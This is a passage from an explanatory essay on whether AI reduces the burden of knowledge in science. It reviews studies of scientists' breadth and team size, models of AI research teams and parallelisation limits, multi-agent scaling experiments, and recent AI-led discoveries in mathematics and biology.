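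Zampa collected the ratings in April 2026, so the agents are older than the model behind the October mathematics results. Those results are consistent with Zampa's, because famous open problems have large literatures and djbinder's list ranks problems by how often papers mention them. AI could solve the best-documented problems in mathematics at a record pace and still do worse on questions that nobody has written about. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also expect AI tools to bring uneven returns, and contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where unexplained observations are scarce.

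Even an AI system that was good at combining distant ideas might not get to spend much time doing so. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that innovate by combining ideas and choose how far apart those ideas should be. Distant combinations fail more often but add more to knowledge when they succeed. A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation replaces it. Automating more research tasks makes every combination easier, especially distant ones, so firms might be expected to choose ideas that are further apart.

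Competition, however, can discourage radical innovation, because a radical innovation opens up more opportunities for everyone and so attracts rivals who will replace the innovator sooner. The weight of this threat in a firm's decision depends on H/(r + H), where H is the number of innovations per year across the economy and r is the interest rate. If r is 5% and there is one innovation every 20 years, the fraction is 0.5. If automation raises H to one innovation every five years, it is 0.8. Firms may then prefer modest improvements that give their rivals less to build on. In the model, the distance between ideas can rise with automation at first and fall later.

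Knowledge grows each year by H × ln Q on average, where H is the number of innovations a year, Q is the factor by which each one multiplies the stock of knowledge, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose firms make ten innovations a year, each adding 5% to the stock. Growth is then 0.49. If automation raises the number to 15 but each adds only 4%, growth rises to 0.59. If each adds only 3%, growth falls to 0.44, even though firms innovate 50% more often.

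The model doesn't generally predict a slowdown like this. Bazzichi and colleagues find in a simulation that growth can slow if firms shorten the distance quickly enough, but it can also keep rising because innovations arrive more often. In the model, automation would never shorten the distance if radical innovations didn't create extra opportunities for rivals. The model always leaves some research tasks to people, so it doesn't describe full automation.

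The slowdown comes from what firms find profitable, not from what their researchers can learn, so it would not be a burden of knowledge in any case. An AI company that kept its discoveries secret could itself pursue the opportunities they created, so it would have less reason to avoid radical ideas. It could also assign some of its copies to unlikely combinations without persuading anyone to risk a career on them. But if competitors were likely to catch up within months, it might still assign nearly all its copies to improvements it could use in its next model.

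## Has AI made human scientists less specialised or their teams smaller?

Human scientists already work with AI, so their publications offer a partial test of whether it eases the burden of knowledge. If a chatbot can fill gaps in a scientist's knowledge, scientists who use one should move between fields more easily and need fewer collaborators. Several studies from 2026 looked for these changes, mostly by comparing papers published before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

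### Moving between fields

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine and related subjects. In 2022 the average scientist published in 2.3 of the study's 26 fields. By 2025 the average had risen to 2.8, about 16% above the earlier trend. The share of scientists who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

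They also measured how far each paper's references departed from those its author had used in the previous three years. On a scale from zero to one, the average distance fell from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then rose to 0.242 in 2025. Scientists were staying closer to their earlier work until 2022, as the burden of knowledge predicts, and then moved further from it. Most of the change came from established scientists. Junior scientists, who have the most left to learn, hardly changed, perhaps because they need a recognisable speciality to get jobs and funding.

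The sample may exaggerate the rise in breadth because it includes only people with at least three papers in the PubMed Central archive between 2023 and 2025, the years when breadth rose. People who publish more tend to cover more fields. But the rise remained when Zheng and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers, so higher output probably doesn't explain all of it.

Showing that AI was responsible is harder. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much of each paper's wording resembled a language model's output. Scientists with more AI-like writing worked in more fields than others, but this gap existed before ChatGPT, although it grew after 2022. People who like to explore may be quicker to try both new tools and new fields.

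Scientists can work across fields by collaborating with people who know those fields, so broad papers tend to come from scientists with varied collaborators. This link was weaker among scientists with AI-like writing, and it weakened further after 2022. AI may have begun to supply some of the knowledge that collaborators used to bring. Another possible explanation is that these scientists already knew several fields and so had less need of such collaborators. Still, scientists in general had collaborators from more fields in 2025 than expected from the earlier trend.

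*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* reports much smaller changes. It reconstructs the publishing histories of 1,754 randomly chosen authors and scores the breadth of their work from zero to one. After adjustments for field, career age and output, breadth was 0.033 higher in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.061). When breadth was measured over each author's last ten papers instead of the last five years, the increase was 0.017 and no longer statistically significant. So some of the apparent broadening probably comes from people publishing more.

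Timing could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Zheng and colleagues count the fields in which someone published in a given year, so their measure can change quickly. The other study's main measure covers the five years before a paper. For a 2024 paper, that means 2019 to 2023, which is mostly before ChatGPT was released.

The same study compares 83 subfields and finds no clear sign that papers or teams changed more after 2022 in subfields with more AI research. But it ranks subfields by their share of AI papers between 2010 and 2018, which may not show where most researchers use chatbots today.

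Working in more fields may not help much without deep knowledge. Papers published up to 2022 scored about 8% higher on the study's citation measure when their authors had one standard deviation more past work in the same subfield. The same increase in breadth made no clear difference. Authors with a long record in a subfield may also be cited more because they are well known there. Still, if AI helps people enter new fields without giving them deep knowledge, it may remove only a small part of the burden.

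### Narrower roles within teams

Scientists' roles within their teams have become slightly narrower. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied 117,211 papers published from 2018 to 2025 in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that covers many sciences and requires authors to state who did what. They grouped these contributions into six kinds of task, such as developing ideas, writing, and handling data and code.

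Before 2022, authors were taking on more kinds of tasks and sharing more of them with co-authors. Both trends then reversed. By 2025, the average author did 0.08 fewer kinds of tasks than in 2022, after adjusting for team size, field and experience. The share of a team that worked on ideas fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share that worked on writing fell by 2.7 points.

These changes are small. If each member of a team of ten did 0.08 fewer kinds of task, the total drop would be less than one person giving up one kind of task. The decline also mostly reversed the earlier rise. In the unadjusted figures, the average author did 3.22 kinds of task in 2018–2019 and 3.21 in 2024–2025.

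Bianchini and Coroama suggest that AI lets people do more alone and makes it easier to hand work to others. For example, a statistician might once have stayed involved in the writing to explain the results. If AI can explain the analysis to whoever is writing, the statistician can leave the writing to them. Researchers could then become "more generalist in what they can do" while each does fewer things. The burden of knowledge concerns what people know, and these records show only what they did, so narrower roles do not mean that the burden has grown.

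The changes appeared in newly formed teams, which wrote about nine in ten of the papers. Teams whose exact members had published together before showed no clear break from their earlier trends. This may be because people find it easier to divide work differently when they have no routines to change. However, ChatGPT became available to everyone at the same time, so Bianchini and Coroama had no unaffected group for comparison. They can't rule out other causes, such as changes in how people collaborated after the pandemic.

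Zheng and colleagues also found narrower roles and less overlap between co-authors. But about 94% of the papers in that part of their study came from PLOS journals, so the finding is hardly independent confirmation.

### Smaller teams or larger ones?

Evidence on team size conflicts. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much AI had altered the text of 144,930 papers in PLOS and Nature journals. It flagged papers published after ChatGPT's release whose estimates were higher than those of 95% of earlier papers, and matched each with a similar paper that had a lower estimate. In PLOS journals, flagged papers had 5.81 authors on average, about 4% fewer than the 6.07 on matched papers. The flagged papers' authors had also been publishing for slightly less time, 17.2 years compared with 17.8. The gap in team size was about as large in Nature journals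 but not statistically significant.

Errors in flagging papers could hide a larger difference. The threshold was set so that 5% of papers from before ChatGPT exceed it. If 5% of later papers written without AI also exceed it, up to a fifth of the flagged PLOS papers and nearly half of the flagged Nature papers could be false positives.

A bigger problem is that a team that polishes its English with a chatbot may still need every member for the experiments. Small teams may also turn to AI because they have nobody else to help with the writing. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that AI replaces collaborators.

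Studies of AI as a research method avoid this problem but have others. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI. On average, the teams behind these papers had 1.33 (19%) fewer members than teams that didn't use AI. Most of the difference was in the number of junior scientists, which averaged 1.99 per team with AI and 2.89 without.

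Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project after 7.3 years instead of 8.7. We would expect this if AI shortened the time it takes to reach the knowledge frontier.

But scientists who use AI may differ from others in ways that also affect their careers. To study how soon scientists became leaders, Hao and colleagues classified them by whether they had ever published a paper that used AI. Someone who writes many papers has more chances both to use AI in one and to lead one. Hao and colleagues also defined a paper's leader as its last author, and since each paper has only one, scientists in smaller teams become leaders sooner even if they learn no faster. The gaps in output and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers,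 but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, examined proposals to a large international funding agency, including those it rejected. Projects that used AI had larger teams, spent more of their budgets on people and took on a wider range of tasks. Their scientific results were only modestly better in the short run, and the gains were concentrated among the most successful projects.

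These findings may be compatible, because a proposal covers a whole project while a paper covers one piece of it. A laboratory that adopts AI might hire people who know how to use it, attempt more work and publish several papers with fewer authors each, so its teams would look larger in proposals and smaller in papers. The studies also cover different kinds of AI. Many of the papers Hao and colleagues identified used older methods, such as programs trained to classify images, which, unlike chatbots, need specialists to run them.

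### Does science as a whole become narrower?

Science as a whole could cover less ground even if individual scientists range more widely, because they might all move to the same topics. Hao and colleagues placed papers on a map of topics, where similar papers lie close together, and compared batches of papers that used AI with equal-sized batches that didn't. The AI papers covered 4.6% less ground. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper, which could lead people to repeat work without noticing. AI papers seem to cluster mainly because AI needs data, so scientists use it where data are plentiful.

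Zheng and colleagues found that publications in major fields became more evenly spread across some 3,000 topics after 2022. This is compatible with the clustering that Hao and colleagues found, because Zheng's team tracked all papers over time, while Hao's team compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't. Only 0.75% of the papers in Hao's sample used AI, so those papers could cluster while science as a whole spread out.

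Language models may also have a narrowing effect. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that an analysis of 5,700 confidential grant proposals and 131,000 awards in the United States between 2021 and 2025 linked the use of language models to more generic ideas that often resembled earlier projects. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* reports that among proposals by the same scientist, those with more help from AI were less novel. Lasting differences between scientists therefore can't explain the link, but it might arise because scientists rely on AI more for routine proposals and write the ambitious ones alone.

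### Why teams might grow before they shrink

AI could make teams larger at some times and smaller at others. In *AI and the Research Team* (2026), the Stellenbosch University economist Fourie models a laboratory with one leader, who supplies judgement, and members who carry out the research. AI takes over a growing share of the members' tasks. This makes research cheaper, so the laboratory does more of it, but each piece of research needs fewer people. The number of members is the amount of research multiplied by the share of tasks that people still do.

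The laboratory's growth depends on how quickly extra research loses value as the leader's attention spreads more thinly. Suppose doubling research raises useful output by about 52% (an exponent, e, of 0.6). The laboratory expands until another unit of research is worth no more than it costs, so with this exponent, halving the cost makes it worth doing nearly six times as much research.

Suppose also that AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. The table shows what happens as AI takes over the tasks. Every column except the first is set to 1 at the start.

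| Share of tasks automated | Cost per unit of research | Amount of research | Human members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 93% | 0.16 | 93 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 316 | 0 |

Writing k for the cost of AI relative to a person, Fourie shows that the number of members peaks when the automated share reaches

(e − k) / (e × (1 − k))

Here that is 0.5 / 0.54, or about 93%. Team size can rise at most once and fall at most once. Teams never grow if AI isn't cheap enough, with k at or above e. They may never shrink if some tasks will always need a person. In this example, if more than about 7% of tasks do, teams keep growing towards a limit.

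The early growth depends on laboratories getting much more money. By the peak in the table, the laboratory spends about 15 times as much on research as at the start, because each extra unit of research is worth its cost. A university laboratory on a fixed grant couldn't do that, so its human team would shrink from the beginning, to 91% of its original size when AI did half the tasks and 43% when AI did 93%. A company that expects large profits from better AI could come closer to Fourie's assumption.

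In this model, the leader needs members to share the work, not to fill gaps in knowledge, so even a clear fall in team size wouldn't show that AI had lifted the burden of knowledge.

### A forecast for 2027 and 2028

To test the model, Fourie looked for the early growth it predicts, which should appear first in fields with little physical work, where AI can do more of the tasks. Fourie followed 2,279 laboratory leaders through 36,186 preprints and found that, through December 2025, author lists had not grown faster for those whose research involved less laboratory or field work. The estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, but well within statistical error.

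This result is weak evidence for or against the model, because capable research agents had barely arrived. Fourie cites a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from early 2026, in which 20% regularly used coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. Most of the surge in use began only in late December 2025. Since teams form long before their papers appear, Fourie expects no visible change in author lists before the second half of 2026.

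The forecast of when teams will peak relies on estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software task that AI can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person. Fourie assumes that when this length equals that of the median research task, AI can do half of the research tasks that don't inherently need a person. For AI to do 93% of them, the length must be about 12 or 13 times that of the median research task. If the median research task took eight hours, AI would have to complete software tasks of about 100 hours half the time.

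Fourie ran 20,000 simulations with different values for costs, the length of research tasks and the pace of AI progress. If laboratories adopted AI immediately, teams whose work AI could do completely would peak in size in early 2027 (median; 90% interval from mid-2026 to early 2028). Allowing six months to two years for adoption and publication moves the median to mid-2028.

Both dates assume that laboratories eventually hand over every task that AI can do. When Fourie let long-run adoption settle between 80% and 100%, only half of the simulations produced a peak. Scientists could prevent a peak by keeping a fifth of the work for themselves, out of caution or because they enjoy it. The dates also assume that progress on software tasks carries over to research, but it may not carry over to tasks with no clear measure of success.

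Fourie ranked 30 fields by how much physical work their papers involved. With the values in the example, team size would peak and then fall in the seven fields with the least physical work, which include theoretical computer science, statistics and two branches of mathematics. Artificial intelligence had the tenth least, which taken literally means that AI research would keep some human tasks and its teams would never shrink. The ranking isn't precise enough to establish this, because the eighth field missed the cut-off by only 0.001 and the amount of physical work is a rough guide to which tasks need a person.

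The main test of the model will be in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science, where Fourie's sample contained no physical work. Fourie plans to examine papers published through the end of 2029. If AI has taken over enough of the work by then and author lists still haven't peaked, some part of the model or its assumptions must be wrong. But author lists are an imperfect guide to employment, because a laboratory can grow by running more projects with the same number of authors on each.

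### From assisted scientists to automated ones

People who use AI still need knowledge to judge its work. An economist can ask a chatbot for a proof in number theory but may not notice a mistake in it. Scientists may therefore keep specialising even when the AI they use covers every field, so their specialisation is only weak evidence that an automated researcher would have to specialise too.

Checking can also limit how much a team gains from AI. Farach et al. (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, asked several teams to produce an empirical paper with tools such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. Members also worked with AI in private sessions, which made it harder to understand each other's work. This was a small pilot under deadline pressure, but it is one of the few studies of teams with access to coding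 agents. Automated researchers could share complete records of their sessions, but a person or another system would still have to check the results.

Human scientists are also harder to compare with copies of a model because only the scientists have careers to protect. Reputation and credit affect how narrowly they specialise and whom they list as co-authors.

If AI did cause some of the broadening that Zheng and colleagues found, that would be better news for automated researchers, because it would mean that even early chatbots knew enough about many fields to be useful in them. But the established scientists who moved furthest may have succeeded because they had years of experience choosing problems and spotting weak results. An AI system without that judgement might gain much less from its wide knowledge.

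The clustering around familiar topics is more likely to carry over to automated researchers, since Zampa's AI-written economics papers also did better on crowded topics. But some of the similarity among grant proposals may come from scientists asking AI for safe ideas, which they expect funders to prefer.

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of the AI's knowledge from the effect of the person's. Researchers could give the same problems to experts with AI, to capable scientists from other fields with AI, and to AI working alone. If the experts did much better than the outsiders, specialist knowledge would still matter for people who use AI. If AI alone did as well as the experts with AI, it would no longer need their knowledge. OpenAI's October results in mathematics resemble the AI-only group, but there was no comparison group of experts or outsiders using the same model.

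## Would large numbers of AI researchers still have to divide and coordinate work?

An AI system that was expert in every relevant field would not need a specialist collaborator to fill gaps in its knowledge, but a project could still involve more work than one copy could finish in time.

Suppose a project takes one copy of such a system 10,000 hours. Working without a break, it would finish in about 14 months. If the work divided perfectly, 100 copies would finish in a little over four days. But if 1,000 of those hours went to steps that each depend on the result of the previous one, 100 copies would need about 45 days and 10,000 copies would need about 42, however much they all know.

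### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a limit of this kind in a model of technological growth. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least make twice as many of the same goods. Doubling the inputs to research may not double progress, because a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results.

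Standard growth models allow for some duplication, as Jones's formula does, but they still imply that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Better tools can raise the limit on how fast progress can go. For example, a good simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once.

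In Trammell's model, effective research effort is therefore the smaller of two quantities: the supply of research inputs, such as automated researchers, and parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. Trammell's example of this technology is the software Anthropic has developed for running teams of agents. If a developer has a million automated researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, it makes only as much progress as it would with 10,000.

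Forethought's toy model can show how a limit on parallel work affects a software-driven takeoff. In the version that accelerates, the number of researchers doubles each time software efficiency doubles, while each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The table adds a ceiling on how many researchers can work productively at once, starting at one.

| Growth in usable researchers per doubling of efficiency | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten |
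|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (no researchers wasted) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 7.5 |
| 1.7-fold | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 12 |
| 1.5-fold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The rows match Trammell's three cases. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the ceiling never limits progress and the usual forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than that but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, progress accelerates more gradually. If it only just keeps up with the difficulty, automation may raise the rate of progress without making progress accelerate. In the toy model, a ceiling that rose even more slowly would make each doubling take longer than the last.

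So r above 1 is necessary for a software-driven takeoff in this model, but not sufficient. Progress could still be very fast without accelerating. If machines were so easy to coordinate that a developer could use 100 times as many researchers from the start, each doubling in the bottom row would take under 15 hours instead of two months.

We don't know which case is right. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so the human record provides little evidence of where the ceiling is. Automated researchers could also work on raising the ceiling, but Trammell points out that this is a research problem too, with the same limits as any other.

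The ceiling also applies only to the number of researchers. A developer that had reached it could still make them better by using its spare computing power to let each copy think for longer or to train a better model. Trammell accepts that AI could speed up research this way, but most models of self-improving AI depend mainly on growth in the number of researchers.

### Experiments that have to wait

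No developer could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell shows that even if each weight in a model could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, far too many even to store. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing the results of earlier experiments.

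Training a model is also sequential, since each update to the weights starts from the previous one. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but the developer would need faster chips or better methods to shorten a long chain of dependent steps.

A small test shows how much time parallel work can save before this becomes a problem. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs, gave a coding agent 16 chips and had it improve the training script of a small neural network. The agent ran 10 to 13 experiments at a time, such as trying six model widths in one round instead of six. It took about 8 hours to reach a result that took about 72 hours in a simulated run with one experiment at a time.

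That is 9 times as fast with 16 times as many chips. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, says that if a share s of the work has to be done in sequence, N chips speed it up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If waiting caused the whole shortfall, s was about 5%, and adding chips could never have made the agent more than about 19 times as fast. But some of the shortfall may have come from experiments that a one-at-a-time search would have skipped. The test also used a single agent, so it involved no coordination between researchers.

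### Easy to coordinate, but too alike

Copies of a model share the same weights, and Trammell notes that they can also start with the same text in their context windows, so one can take over exactly where another left off. A person who joins a project halfway needs weeks of explanation. Copies can also share code and experiment logs, and presumably won't leave to start a rival company. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together.

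AI researchers would still have to limit what they tell one another. If 1,000 copies of a model each wrote a 1,000-token summary every hour, a copy that read every summary would fill a million-token context window each hour. A person or program would have to decide which copies need which results.

A more serious problem is that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that even if copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred of them might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

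Specialisation prevents some duplication among human researchers without anyone planning it. An expert on fluids and an expert on group theory rarely work on the same question, because neither could do the other's job. Copies of one generalist AI could work in either field, and might all pick the question that looks most promising.

Suppose 100 agents each choose one of 100 approaches to a problem. If they choose at random, they will try about 63 different approaches. If they all favor the same ten, so that each agent has a 90% chance of choosing one of those, they will try only about 19.

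A coordinator could give each of 100 agents a different approach to try. This works well when someone can list the approaches in advance. But if the coordinator is a copy of the same model as the agents, it may leave out an unlikely idea that they would also have ignored.

Trammell calls the lack of diversity a severe limitation today but doesn't expect it to last. Neural networks are easier to change than brains, so further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Developers might then bring back specialists because they want researchers who disagree, even if one system could learn the whole field.

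### What happens when developers add agents?

Statistics offers a simple way to see how much correlated mistakes matter. If N agents estimate the same quantity and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent agents:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, ten agents are worth about five independent ones, 100 are worth about nine, and a million are worth just under ten. Reducing the correlation to 0.01 would raise the limit from ten to 100, so beyond a certain point, making the agents less alike helps far more than adding more of them.

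Experiments with language models show a similar pattern. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that when agents with the same model, prompt and settings vote on an answer, the gain from each extra agent soon falls towards zero. More varied teams can do better with far fewer agents because they have more sources of information that don't repeat one another.

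*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. It proposes a way to estimate, from a small pilot, how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and whether the gains from adding agents would continue or reach a hard ceiling. Developers could use the estimate to check whether mixing different models or restricting which agents can communicate makes a difference.

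Agents that talk to each other can also do worse as their number grows. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) covers mostly experiments from 2024, in which agents discussed a question before answering. In one experiment, three agents did best. In another, results improved clearly from three agents to five but little more up to nine. In a third, accuracy dropped significantly between five and ten. When agents voted without discussion, accuracy kept rising modestly up to 40 agents.

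*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also finds that performance rises to a peak and then falls as agents are added. On abstract algebra and formal logic, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, dropped by about 27% when the number of agents increased from one to eight, because repeated information and conflicting arguments disrupted its reasoning. Extra agents did less harm on questions that mainly required recalling facts.

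The number of tokens these teams used grew with the square of their size. We would expect this if every agent reads what every other agent writes, because 8 agents then have 56 one-way channels between them and 10,000 agents have about 100 million. A large team has to split into groups or pass its results through a few coordinators.

The best way to organize AI agents depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks and 260 configurations. More capable models did better on average under every structure, but a structure that didn't suit the task made performance worse.

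These results don't mean AI research teams will perform best with five members. Many of the experiments used short questions with one right answer, and every agent tried to answer the whole question. In research, agents can divide the work, with one writing code while another checks the data for errors. Shared mistakes also do less damage when there is a reliable test, such as a computer-checked proof, because the team succeeds if one agent finds the answer. They matter more when copies of a model have to agree on what to try next or whether to believe an ambiguous result.

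### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The largest team so far worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and succeeded about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

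OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and proved that those can break down too. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It used its coding tool Codex to collect their most useful insights and passed these on. The winning group had received this help.

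People therefore helped keep the agents from duplicating one another's work. The agents seem to have worked mostly separately. On Navier–Stokes, they produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for roughly every 48,000 tokens.

We can't tell from this how much the team gained from its size. OpenAI doesn't report what 1,000 agents would have achieved with the same model and hints, and it switched to a better-trained version of the model during the project. The Euler result isn't a comparison because it was a different problem. Perhaps 9,000 of the agents added nothing. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars, and a company in a hurry has little reason to look for the smallest team that could solve the problem.

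The agents also started from an unusual idea that people had found. Most mathematicians in the area relied on computer simulations, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a breakdown from infinitely many well-behaved layers. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on their work. Thousands of copies of one model extended their method very quickly, but we don't know whether the copies would have looked beyond simulations without it.

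The starting point is also in dispute. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, the agents had less left to do in their 88 hours than it appears.

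### A search that divides easily

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a very different project, in which about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss unexpected ones. A human expert can notice unexpected features but can't read billions of sequences.

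The agents searched 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One of the most promising was a family of enzymes that sits beside a long series of repeated DNA units. Claude noticed the repeats by reading the sequences directly. The family's function was still unknown when Anthropic announced the discovery.

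This work is close to ideal for a large team because an agent can examine one stretch of DNA without waiting for results on other stretches. A single agent working at the same speed would have needed more than two years. Choosing the best 20 candidates is harder to divide because someone has to compare them, and laboratory tests take time no matter how many agents are available.

Even here, a single total doesn't show how much each extra agent contributed. Anthropic would have to repeat the search with, say, 100 and 300 agents and compare what each team found in 21 hours. It is also unclear how much direction came from people. Anthropic says the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists", but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen expert said the finding matched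 research his team had been sharing with Claude. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biology team can't access them.

### How to find the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Trammell suggests using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as efficiently as possible. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Experimenters could then improve the coordination tools and measure how much that size changes.

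The time has to be fixed because improvements get harder to find as a project goes on. In a test by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents tried to reduce the number of training steps from a baseline of 3,290 to the human record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap in its first day and had closed 82% after nearly nine days. If ten agents worked for a day and also made only twice as much progress as one, the cause could be that the problem had become harder, that the agents had duplicated each other's work, or both. Running one agent for longer would help separate these causes because it shows how quickly the problem gets harder.

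Existing experiments on the contest don't test how splitting a fixed budget among more agents affects progress. METR (2026) proposes comparing people and agents by how much progress they make on a given budget, and estimates that a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. But the same budget could pay for one agent for a month or 30 agents for a day.

Experimenters would also have to decide how to divide the chips among agents. If the total is fixed, each agent in a larger team can run fewer experiments, so the team may do badly for lack of chips. If every agent gets its own chips, a larger team may do well only because it runs more experiments. Experimenters could separate the effect of team size from the effect of chips by also giving a single agent all the chips, as SkyPilot did.

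A large company could afford to run a thousand agents with one chip each for a week, which would use 168,000 chip-hours. For comparison, the agents in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) used about 14,000 chip-hours over two weeks to complete about 10,000 training runs.

Trammell also suggests a test that would take fewer resources, based on the contest's history. If past improvements work independently, different agents could have found them at the same time, but if each one helps only in combination with earlier ones, agents would probably have had to find them in order. METR (2026) has sorted the contest's records by how much expertise they took and where the ideas came from. Some improvements look independent, such as upgrading to a newer version of a software library. Others build on earlier choices, such as lowering a limit on the model's output scores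 from 30 to 15. Researchers could remove improvements one at a time, and in combinations, to see which still work without the others.

A single experiment would show roughly how many agents can work together now, but Trammell's three cases depend on how quickly that number grows. Developers would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models and coordination tools. They would also need to try it on larger models, because a training run that lasts weeks allows far fewer rounds of trial and error than one that takes an hour or two.

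## What else limits research once knowledge is cheap?

AI researchers that knew their whole field and coordinated perfectly would still have to test their ideas. If half of a project's time went on waiting for experiments, doing everything else instantly would only double its speed. Benjamin Jones, who described the burden of knowledge, has also modelled how much the slow parts of research hold back the rest.

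### Jones's task model

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones divides research into tasks such as choosing a question, collecting data, writing code and testing a result. AI's effect on progress then depends on what share of the tasks it can do, how productive it is at them and how much slow progress on some tasks limits the others.

Progress in the model is an average of the output on every task. For n tasks with outputs r₁ to rₙ, it is proportional to

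((r₁^θ + r₂^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / n)^(1/θ)

The parameter θ sets the kind of average. If θ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and high output on one task makes up for low output on another. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so any task with low output becomes a bottleneck for the whole project. If θ is −1, the formula gives the harmonic average, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/r. In the San Francisco talk, Jones compares research to a rocket with a thousand parts, which won't fly without its engine however good the other parts are.

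Suppose output, r, is 1 on every task, and AI then makes half of the tasks instant and free, so that r is infinite for those tasks. The average of 1/r falls from 1 to 0.5, so the rate of progress, which is the reciprocal of that average, only doubles. The table shows other cases.

| Share of tasks AI speeds up | Progress if AI is 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
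| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
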